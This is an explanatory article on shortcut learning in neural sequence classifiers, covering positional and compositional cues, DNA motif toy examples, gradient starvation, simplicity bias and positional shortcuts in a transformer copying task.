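# Shortcut learning from position and composition in neural sequence classifiers, and training methods against it

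## What is a shortcut in a sequence classifier?

A sequence classifier is a model that takes an ordered list of symbols or values and outputs a class, either for the whole list or for one position in it. Examples include spam filters, programs that find where a protein binds to DNA, and programs that sort heartbeat recordings into normal and abnormal. Most sequence classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples without being given the rule they ought to find. A network can therefore reach high accuracy with an unintended rule, such as one based on the length of a text, the position of a signal or the frequency of a few letters. It then fails on data where those properties no longer correlate with the class.

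Researchers call this shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists other names for it, including "spurious correlations" and "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, it could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

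### How training arrives at a rule

Neural networks compute with numbers, so symbols first have to become vectors. For DNA, the usual scheme is one-hot encoding, which turns A into (1,0,0,0), C into (0,1,0,0), G into (0,0,1,0) and T into (0,0,0,1). A string of L letters becomes a table with L rows and four columns. *iPro-CSAF*, a classifier for promoters (the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts), uses this encoding. Words get longer vectors, and the network learns the values in them.

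Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list four parts of any trained classifier: a representation of the input, a function that turns it into a probability for each class, a loss that measures the error, and an algorithm that lowers the loss. In logistic regression, the simplest case, the model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, sums the results, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total $z$ into a probability $\hat{y} = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct class. In the book's example, a model assigns a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative.

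Training then adjusts the weights in small steps. For each example, gradient descent replaces $w_j$ by $w_j - \eta(\hat{y} - y)x_j$, where $y$ is the true label (1 or 0) and $\eta$ is a small step size. A neural network stacks many such units and adjusts all their weights on the same principle. Each adjustment depends on the error and the value of the feature, not on whether the feature has anything to do with the class outside the dataset.

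### Eight strings and too many rules

Suppose a biologist wants a detector for the motif GATA. A motif is a short DNA pattern with a biological function, such as a binding site for a protein. The training set has four positives, which contain the motif, and four negatives, which do not.

| Positives | G or C letters | Negatives | G or C letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCCAGATACGGC | 8 | ATTCAAGTTACA | 3 |
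| CGTCGATAGCCG | 8 | TAGAATCTTAAC | 3 |
| GGCTGATACCAG | 7 | CTAATGTTACGA | 4 |
| CCGGGATATGCC | 8 | ATGTTCAATTCA | 3 |

The positives have two other things in common. GATA always occupies letters 5 to 8, the exact centre, and the GC content (the share of letters that are G or C) is about twice that of the negatives. So at least three rules classify all eight strings correctly. The motif rule labels a string positive if GATA occurs anywhere in it, the centre rule if letters 5 to 8 are GATA, and the GC rule if six or more letters are G or C. New strings from the same source would not help to choose between the rules, because all three would classify those correctly too.

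It takes strings of another kind. Each of the three below is an edit of the first positive.

| New string | What changed | Motif rule | Centre rule | GC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTAGATATCAT | motif in place, surroundings now poor in G and C | positive | positive | negative |
| GATAGCCACGGC | motif moved to the start, same letters | positive | negative | positive |
| ACGTGCAGCAGC | same letters, shuffled, no motif | negative | negative | positive |

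Other rules also fit the training set perfectly. One is "positive if the fifth letter is G", under which all three new strings are positive. More generally, Bell and Wang (2024) argue in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm will find.

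A low training loss does not show which feature a classifier uses. For example, suppose a logistic regression has two ready-made features, $x_1 = 1$ if the motif is present and $x_2 = 1$ if the string is rich in G and C. In the training set the two are always equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the loss. With $b = -3$, any pair of weights that adds up to 6, such as (6, 0) or (0, 6), gives every positive a probability of 0.95 and every negative 0.05, for a loss of 0.05 per string. On the shuffled string, where $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, (6, 0) gives a probability of 0.05 and (0, 6) gives 0.95. Gradient descent from zero would split the weight evenly and give 0.5. Real networks have to build their features from raw letters, and some features are easier to build than others, which biases training toward those features.

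The shortcuts a classifier can learn also depend on its architecture. *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* describes a DNA classifier in which 16 filters each scan the sequence 24 letters at a time. The network keeps each filter's highest response, but not its location, and computes one probability from those 16 numbers. Such a network can hardly learn the centre rule. It could still learn something close to the GC rule, since a filter that responds to every G and C would be enough.

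The toy example is tidier than real data, but its two accidents are realistic. Biologists often locate binding sites with ChIP-seq, an experiment that yields peaks along the genome where a protein binds, and then cut out the sequence around each peak. Motifs cluster in the middle of these sequences because the protein is expected to bind its motif at the centre of a peak, as the documentation of the plotting tool *TFmotifView* explains. The difference in GC content depends on the negative set, the example sequences without the property. Researchers can draw negatives from the genome with matched GC content or make them by shuffling the positives. *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions* compares these two options.

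### Intended rules and learned rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest contains all possible rules, most of which solve nothing. Within it are the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new examples from the same source, as a rule that memorised the four positive strings above would. A smaller set of rules also works on such examples, which is what most benchmarks test. This set contains both shortcuts and the intended rule, but only the intended rule keeps working when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

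Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset of images of stars and moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The two classes could be separated by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A standard fully connected network with three layers learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the link between location and class was broken. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut.

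A *cue* is any property of the input that helps predict the label in the training data. The *core feature* is the property that defines the class and keeps predicting it when conditions change. In the toy example, this is the presence of GATA. A *shortcut* is a decision rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the conditions where the model must work.

Two kinds of cue matter most for sequences. A *positional cue* is a signal's place in the sequence, or the sequence's length, used as evidence for the label. A *compositional cue* is the frequency of letters, short strings or words, regardless of their order. In DNA, GC content is the crudest example, and counts of k-mers (strings of k consecutive letters) are a finer one. Some cues are *dataset artefacts*, regularities that come from how people collected, wrote or selected the examples, as the hospital's metal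 token did. Others reflect correlations already present in the world, such as waterbirds appearing more often in front of water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates these from correlations that sampling introduces, but a classifier can build a shortcut on either.

"Compositional" here refers to the make-up of a sequence, as in the composition of an alloy. A compositional cue is unrelated to compositional generalisation, which in machine learning means the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, for example, study that ability by training models on some sequences of operations, such as sorting and filtering, and testing them on new ones.

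*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that in training the spurious feature carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and that in deployment it carry none. Under this definition, GC content in the toy dataset is not a spurious feature, because the motif alone determines the label. Yet the GC rule is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues.

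*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes structural failures from underspecified problems. In a structural failure, the cue adds predictive power within the dataset. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the image, so a classifier that ignored the ink would score worse on that data. In an underspecified problem, the cue is redundant, and good and bad rules can fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in random seed could then score equally on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data, and even adopt different shortcuts. A training method that stops a classifier from using the cue therefore lowers accuracy on the original data in a structural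 failure, but need not do so in an underspecified problem.

### A shortcut for whom?

The intended rule depends on the task, so it is "in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it. For example, the background of a bird photo is a distraction if the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the body is the distraction.

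Whether GC content is a shortcut also depends on the task. *Computational identification of ultra-conserved elements in the human genome* describes a classifier for stretches of DNA that evolution has left almost unchanged. These have a GC content of 37%, against 42% for the genome as a whole, and the researchers deliberately chose GC content as one of nine features. It is valid evidence for telling these elements from other human sequences, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what a stretch of DNA does. Some cues are valid only in part. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) points out that richness in A and T helps a bacterial promoter at certain positions and has no effect at others.

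Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that researchers object to a correlation on at least four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. A correlation may be objectionable on one ground but not another. For example, a cue that no human would use may still generalise well. For sequence classifiers, failure to generalise is the ground best suited to experiment, but someone must specify where the model will be used.

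Some reliance on a cue can also be harmless. With weights (4, 2), the small model above relies partly on GC content, but it still classifies both of these strings correctly, giving 0.73 to one with the motif and little G or C, and 0.27 to a GC-rich one without the motif. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) distinguishes mathematically between relying on a cue and being misled by it, using a model with two features. Training can shift weight towards a cue without the cue determining the decision, and the same trained model can be safe on one kind of new data and fail on another.

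### Three ways to test for a shortcut

One test gives the model only part of the input, leaving out the part that should matter. In the toy dataset this means blanking out letters 5 to 8. The positives still have six or seven G or C letters among the remaining eight, and the negatives two or three, so a classifier could reach 100% accuracy without seeing the motif. High accuracy on partial input therefore shows that a usable cue exists, but not that a model with the full input relies on it, as *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) argues. A dataset can also contain a shortcut when accuracy on partial input is low. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) constructed datasets with trivial patterns that were visible only in the full input, and the partial-input models failed on them.

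Another test shuffles the letters of a positive string, which destroys order but keeps composition. A classifier that still predicts "positive" cannot be relying on the motif. *Out of Order* (2020) applied this test to the text classifiers of its day, which mostly kept their predictions when the words were scrambled. The kind of shuffle matters because moving single letters preserves GC content but changes the k-mer counts. A classifier that relies on k-mers may therefore change its prediction, and so pass the test, without having learned anything about function. If the task does not depend on order, keeping the same prediction after a shuffle is not a flaw.

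The most direct test for a shortcut is a *shifted test*, a test set in which the link between cue and label is absent or reversed. If half the positives and half the negatives are rich in G and C, the GC rule scores 50%. If all the negatives are GC-rich and all the positives GC-poor, it scores zero. The motif rule scores 100% on both sets. The reversed set is more informative, because a classifier that had learned nothing would also score 50% on the first. A milder variant keeps the original data and reports accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue value; the lowest figure is the *worst-group accuracy*. Researchers can also edit one example at a time, as with the three new strings above. For DNA, software such as *inMOTIFin* (2025) automates this by inserting motifs into background sequences of a chosen GC content.

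### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is misleading when one class is much larger than the other, so many papers report other scores. TP and TN are the numbers of positives and negatives that a classifier labels correctly, FP is the number of negatives it labels positive, and FN is the number of positives it labels negative.

- F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the positives and most of its positive answers are right.
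- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true and predicted labels, from −1 when every answer is wrong, through 0 for chance, to +1 when every answer is right.

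The choice of metric can change how good a classifier looks. If 90% of the examples are positive, a model that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95, but an AUROC of 0.5 and an MCC of 0. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, prefer the MCC because it is high only when a classifier identifies most positives and most negatives correctly, and most of its predictions of each class are right. However, no metric can make up for the wrong test set. The GC rule scores a perfect 1 on all four metrics when tested on new strings from the toy example's own source, but its MCC is −1 on the reversed set.

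## Why does training favour the easier cue?

Two cues can predict the training labels equally well but differ in how easily a network can use them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network extracts it from the input.

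In the toy DNA dataset, the motif and the GC content both have a predictivity of 100%, but GC content is more available. A weighted sum over the one-hot table measures GC content, and all 12 letters contribute to the sum. No weighted sum of single letters can detect GATA at an unknown position, because detecting it requires recognising four particular letters in a row.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

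Hermann and colleagues generated each example from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature and a core feature. They drew each number from a bell curve centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, so $\mu$ sets the feature's predictivity. With $\mu = 1.28$, the sign of the number matches the label 90% of the time. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor, which sets the feature's availability, and placed the result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The input was the sum of the two vectors. The core feature was always 90% predictive, and the shortcut was never more predictive than that.

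After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. Its *reliance* on the shortcut, on a scale from −1 to 1, is how closely its answers follow the sign of the shortcut minus how closely they follow the sign of the core feature. Some reliance can be justified because the shortcut carries information. The researchers therefore subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier and called the difference the *shortcut bias*.

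When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it.

A proof for very wide two-layer networks supports the same conclusion. In a linear network, a feature's amplification $a$ does not change how sensitive the output is to that feature. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. By this formula, a cue that is right 60% of the time ($\mu = 0.25$) affects the output more than one that is right 90% of the time if the first cue's amplification is more than about five times as large. The proof assumes that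 the examples of each class lie close together, which is often untrue of real data.

The image experiments used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. On drawings of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, the network was biased toward the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. On photos of waterbirds and landbirds, the bird was 99% predictive and the researchers varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on those images. These results are good evidence that availability matters outside synthetic data, although nobody can set the availability of a natural background as exactly as an amplification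 factor.

### The first gradient step

Logistic regression shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the shortcut has scale 5 and is right 95% of the time, so that $x_s = 5y$ in 95% of the examples and $-5y$ in the rest. The core feature has scale 1 and is always right, so $x_c = y$. The model computes $z = w_s x_s + w_c x_c$. With labels of +1 and −1 the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$, and gradient descent moves each weight $w_j$ in proportion to the average over the examples of

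$$y\,x_j \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{yz}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. With both weights at zero, it is 0.5 for every example, so the expected gradients (with the sign that lowers the loss) are:

- for the shortcut, $0.5 \times (0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 5) = 2.25$
- for the core feature, $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$

The shortcut's weight therefore grows 4.5 times as fast. The output multiplies each weight by its feature, so the shortcut's contribution to the output grows by $2.25 \times 5 = 11.25$ while the core feature's grows by 0.5, which is 22.5 times as fast. A larger scale increases both the weight's gradient and its effect on the output. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the general condition for the shortcut to be learned first, $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$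 are the scales of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the shortcut's predictivity. The condition holds here, since 4.5 > 1.

The table tracks the same model during training with a step size of 0.2. "Majority" examples are the 95% for which the shortcut is right, and "minority" examples are the other 5%.

| Steps | Shortcut's contribution | Core feature's contribution | Error factor, majority | Error factor, minority |
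|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| about 120 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

After one training step, the model classifies the majority examples correctly with over 90% confidence, so they almost stop contributing to the gradient. The model would also have learned the core feature from these examples, which predicts the label correctly in all of them, but the gradient for that feature falls from 0.5 to 0.13.

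This explains only the early phase. The model still misclassifies the minority examples, where the shortcut is wrong, so training on them keeps increasing the core feature's weight and reducing the shortcut's. After about 120 steps, the core feature's contribution exceeds the shortcut's, and the model classifies every example correctly. A linear model can therefore rely on the shortcut at first and later shift to the core feature. If the shortcut had been right in every example, there would have been no minority examples to cause this shift.

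### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in which frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a theorem. They give each feature a strength $s$, and write $z^*$ for the network's response to the feature at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

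$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2. They prove that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features overlap in the examples and differ in strength. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

In the simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When only a curve could separate the classes, the network learned a curve. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate, even though a curve would have separated the classes by a much wider margin. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

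Their best-known test, on Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence for starvation because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The dataset contains handwritten digits in two colours, and colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in testing. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. A classifier that maximised training accuracy would therefore have used colour with or without starvation.

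The theory also faces two objections. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem concerns the end of training and does not show that gradients shrink from step to step.

### Simplicity bias

A cue's simplicity, as well as its scale, can make it easy to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A feature needs one piece if positives lie above zero and negatives below, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

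They built inputs with 50 coordinates, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. One coordinate was linear and the other 49 had five bands each. They then trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. To see which coordinates a network used, they replaced some of them with values drawn at random from other examples. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced performance to chance. Scrambling all 49 banded coordinates had no effect, even on the network's confidence. Yet the same networks could learn the banded coordinates to 100% accuracy when the linear one was absent.

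More surprisingly, this persisted when the simple cue was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the seven-band coordinates could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the linear coordinate and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not fix this. This result is stronger than the one for logistic regression above, where training on the 5% of exceptions eventually corrected the model. Here the networks fitted up to 99.9% of the training data, so they had learned most of the exceptions without learning a rule that covered them.

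These datasets are extreme by design, and banded coordinates are an unusual kind of feature, but real data also contain linear cues, such as GC content.

### When the core feature is just as simple

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is neither noisy nor complicated. They study tasks where the core feature is linear and always predicts the label correctly, while the shortcut has two values and is only partly predictive. They find two ways a linear classifier can still come to rely on the shortcut.

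One reason is that gradient descent learns the shortcut early and takes very long to reduce its influence. Their simplest task has the same form as the worked example, and they identify the first gradient step as the point where the model learns the correlation. Given unlimited time, gradient descent converges to the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary. In this task, that classifier ignores the shortcut. But the shortcut's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the worked example, the shortcut's contribution levels off near 1.5 instead of returning to zero, while the core feature's contribution keeps growing at a decreasing rate.

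The other way persists even with unlimited training. In real images the core feature has many dimensions, and fitting every example with it takes larger weights as the number of examples grows. A classifier can use the shortcut for the majority and fit only the few exceptions with the core feature. This takes smaller weights overall, so it is the max-margin solution, which the classifier converges to as training continues.

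To isolate the first mechanism in neural networks, researchers took a balanced dataset and duplicated the examples that agreed with the shortcut until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating examples does not change which decision boundaries fit the data, yet networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut.

In all of these accounts, a cue that quickly fits most of the data can leave too little pressure to learn the rest. Shah and colleagues argue that the shortcut has to be simpler, Hermann and colleagues that it has to be more available, and Nagarajan and colleagues that a correlation with few exceptions is enough. The accounts also differ on whether the problem arises in the first steps of training, during the long period before convergence, or in the final solution.

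### Does the core feature catch up?

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, examine that last question theoretically in networks that learn their own features. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

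A two-layer ReLU network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Early on, the shortcut and the core feature grow at similar rates, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the shortcut classifies the majority confidently, it suppresses the growth of the core feature. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the minority, even with enough data to have learned the core feature if the shortcut were absent.

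In their simulations with more exceptions, the shortcut instead rises, overshoots and shrinks, as in the table above, and some of the units then learn the core feature. The shortcut does not disappear, because other units keep it. Their proof covers this case only in a simplified version with one unit.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a shortcut seems to help a model learn the task. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. A run succeeded if the model ever reached 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut was always wrong. With two layers and two attention heads (the parts that combine information across positions), no run succeeded when the shortcut was right in 50% of training examples, but 77% did when it was right in 90%. The figures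 were the same when the shortcut was whether the first integer was odd or even, a positional cue.

Their explanation is that the model quickly fits the majority using the shortcut, after which the exceptions dominate the gradient. This explanation is incomplete, because the exceptions also produced about nine times as much gradient as the majority in one-layer, one-head models, yet none of those runs succeeded at 90%. The shortcut carries no information at 50%, so the failures there show that the sum rule is hard to learn even when no shortcut interferes.

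The amount of training data also affects which cue a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and its errors. Correcting a shortcut that is wrong 5% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per example. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. More data should therefore move a network from the shortcut to the core feature, but only if the shortcut makes mistakes. They report that neural networks switched features in the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark.

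Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, gave networks five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, and one harder cue that was always right. With 8,000 examples, transformers and fully connected networks both fitted about 99.9% of the training data but often failed to learn the perfect cue when it was complex. The five weak cues together can be right only about 68% of the time, so networks that missed the perfect cue must have memorised much of the rest. With unlimited fresh examples, which rule out memorising, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse. The transformers were much larger and had different training settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

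### Disputed causes

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, challenge the idea that shortcuts dominate mainly because training converges to a max-margin solution. They found that the shortcut still dominated in linear networks trained with squared error, which does not keep falling as margins grow. Its dominance depended on the spread of the data within each group. In their formula, if group averages are at right angles and have length 1, and the average variance is 0.5, the direction of a group with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and that of a group with 5% gets 0.09. With no variance, both get 1.

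Lim and colleagues therefore consider the small-variance assumption in Hermann and colleagues' proof risky. Lim and colleagues' result is still consistent with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond what is statistically optimal for the training data. Lim and colleagues count all reliance, and their linear solution is the best linear fit to the training data.

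The effect of randomness in training is also unsettled. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* concludes that computing each gradient from the full dataset favours shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that training favours the shortcut even with random batches. But their proof requires very large batches, whose gradients contain little noise, and covers a limited training run, whereas the game-theoretic result concerns which features survive in the long run.

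## How does a transformer learn a position instead of a rule?

A transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single letters) and turns each token into a vector. Its stacked layers then use an operation called attention to move information between tokens. Attention alone doesn't account for the order of tokens, so designers supply position by other means, and during training the network can learn to use position as a shortcut.

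### How position enters the network

In an attention layer, each token's vector $x_i$ gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_i = W_K x_i$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the network learns. The score $q_i^\top k_j$ measures how well token $j$'s key matches token $i$'s query. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i^\top k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i^\top k_m}}.$$

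The layer's output for token $i$ is the sum of all the tokens' vectors, each multiplied by its weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and by a third learned matrix, $W_V$. The formula doesn't use the tokens' positions, so shuffling the other tokens leaves the output for token $i$ unchanged.

One remedy is a position embedding, a vector for "first", "second" and so on, which the network adds or appends to each token's vector. Relative encodings instead make the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the score, where $m$ is a fixed slope, so distant tokens get less weight. RoPE (rotary positional encoding) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on position only through the distance between the tokens.

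The causal mask also carries information about order. Language models predict the next token, so the mask sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero for every token $j$ that comes after $i$. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that this makes it possible to train a transformer with no position encoding. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a trend in recent models toward varying the encoding between layers, for example by using RoPE in layers that cover only nearby tokens and no encoding in layers that cover the whole text.

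### A copying task with two solutions

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a small transformer learns a positional shortcut and when it learns the intended rule. In the task, a trigger token appears twice in each sequence. The model has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first. Random filler comes before each trigger, and in training the two stretches have the same length, called the gap $\ell$.

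In the table, X is the trigger and the training gap is 3.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | c | f | b | X | k | d | a | f | X | k |
| Test sequence | c | X | k | f | b | d | a | f | X | k |

The second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$, and the token to copy is at $\ell + 2$, which equals $(T+1)/2$. A model that always copies the middle token therefore gets every training sequence right. The intended rule is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. An induction head is an attention mechanism that does this. In the test sequence the gaps are 1 and 5, so an induction head copies k, while a model that copies the middle token outputs b.

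### What one gradient step does

The model has a single layer. Each input vector has three one-hot parts, which encode the token's position, the token itself, and the token before it. One matrix $W$ replaces the query and key matrices, so the attention score from the last position $T$ to position $s$ is $x_s^\top W x_T$. Each entry of $W$ links one feature of the last token to one feature of an earlier token. All the weights start at zero, and training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix $W_V$ followed by one on $W$.

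All attention scores start at zero, so every token gets the same weight, $1/T$. Because the answer is always somewhere in the sequence, the step on $W_V$ makes the layer copy, so that attention to a token raises the probability of predicting that token. The step on $W$ then raises the scores of the positions where more attention would have helped. These are position $\ell+2$, which holds the answer, and position $\ell+3$, whose vector records the answer as its previous token.

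The step strengthens links to every feature that these positions have in common across sequences, whether or not the feature defines the task. The answer itself varies, so links to particular answers nearly average out. Two features remain: the positions, and the fact that the token before the answer is the trigger $w$. With a fixed gap and one possible trigger, the result is

$$W \propto \frac{1}{T}\begin{bmatrix} p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3}\\ 0\\ e_w\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} p_T^\top & e_w^\top & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

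where $p$ stands for a position and $e$ for a token. Multiplied out, this contains a positional link, from the last position $T$ to positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$, and a content link, from a trigger at the end to any token that follows the same trigger. It also contains two mixed links, which Kawata and colleagues leave out of their simplified explanation. A single step therefore creates both the shortcut and the rule, with equal strength.

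Having more triggers favors the shortcut, because all triggers share the positional link but each needs its own content link. With $N_{\text{trg}}$ equally common triggers, each content link is only $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ as strong as it would be with one trigger.

Varying the gap favors the content link instead. Each gap needs its own positional link, such as from position 9 to 5 for a gap of 3, or from 11 to 6 for a gap of 4. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$, that gap's link has strength $q_\ell/(2\ell+3)$. The content link is the same for every gap, so its strength is the sum of these terms. The next table applies the simplified formula to the test sequence above, assuming two triggers.

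| Gaps in training | Score of position 5 (the middle) | Score of position 3 (after the trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally common | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The gradient step is large, so the real scores are these numbers multiplied by a large factor, and softmax gives nearly all the weight to the higher one. Kawata and colleagues plotted the trained matrix for the same two settings and found the same reversal.

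The middle rule is correct for every training sequence in both settings. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, its predictivity stays at 100% while its availability falls. In the logistic regression example, by contrast, only sequences that contradicted the shortcut could correct the model.

### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the gaps by comparing the strongest positional link with the sum of all of them:

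$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

They call this the max-sum ratio. It uses $\ell$ in place of $2\ell+3$, which changes the result only by a constant factor.

- For a fixed gap of 3, there is only one term, so $R = 1$.
- For gaps 3 to 8, equally common, $R = \frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+\dots+1/8} \approx 0.27$.
- For gaps 8 to 13, equally common, $R = \frac{1/8}{1/8+1/9+\dots+1/13} \approx 0.21$.

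The last two ranges both contain six gaps, but the range with longer gaps has a lower ratio because the reciprocals of its gaps are closer to equal. With six gaps, the ratio cannot fall below 1/6.

In their main theorem, the threshold is on the order of $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The trained model copies correctly, whatever the two gaps are, if the ratio is far enough below this threshold, and it fails on some sequences if the ratio is far enough above it. The theorem does not give the constants, so it does not determine whether a ratio of 0.27 is low enough for two triggers.

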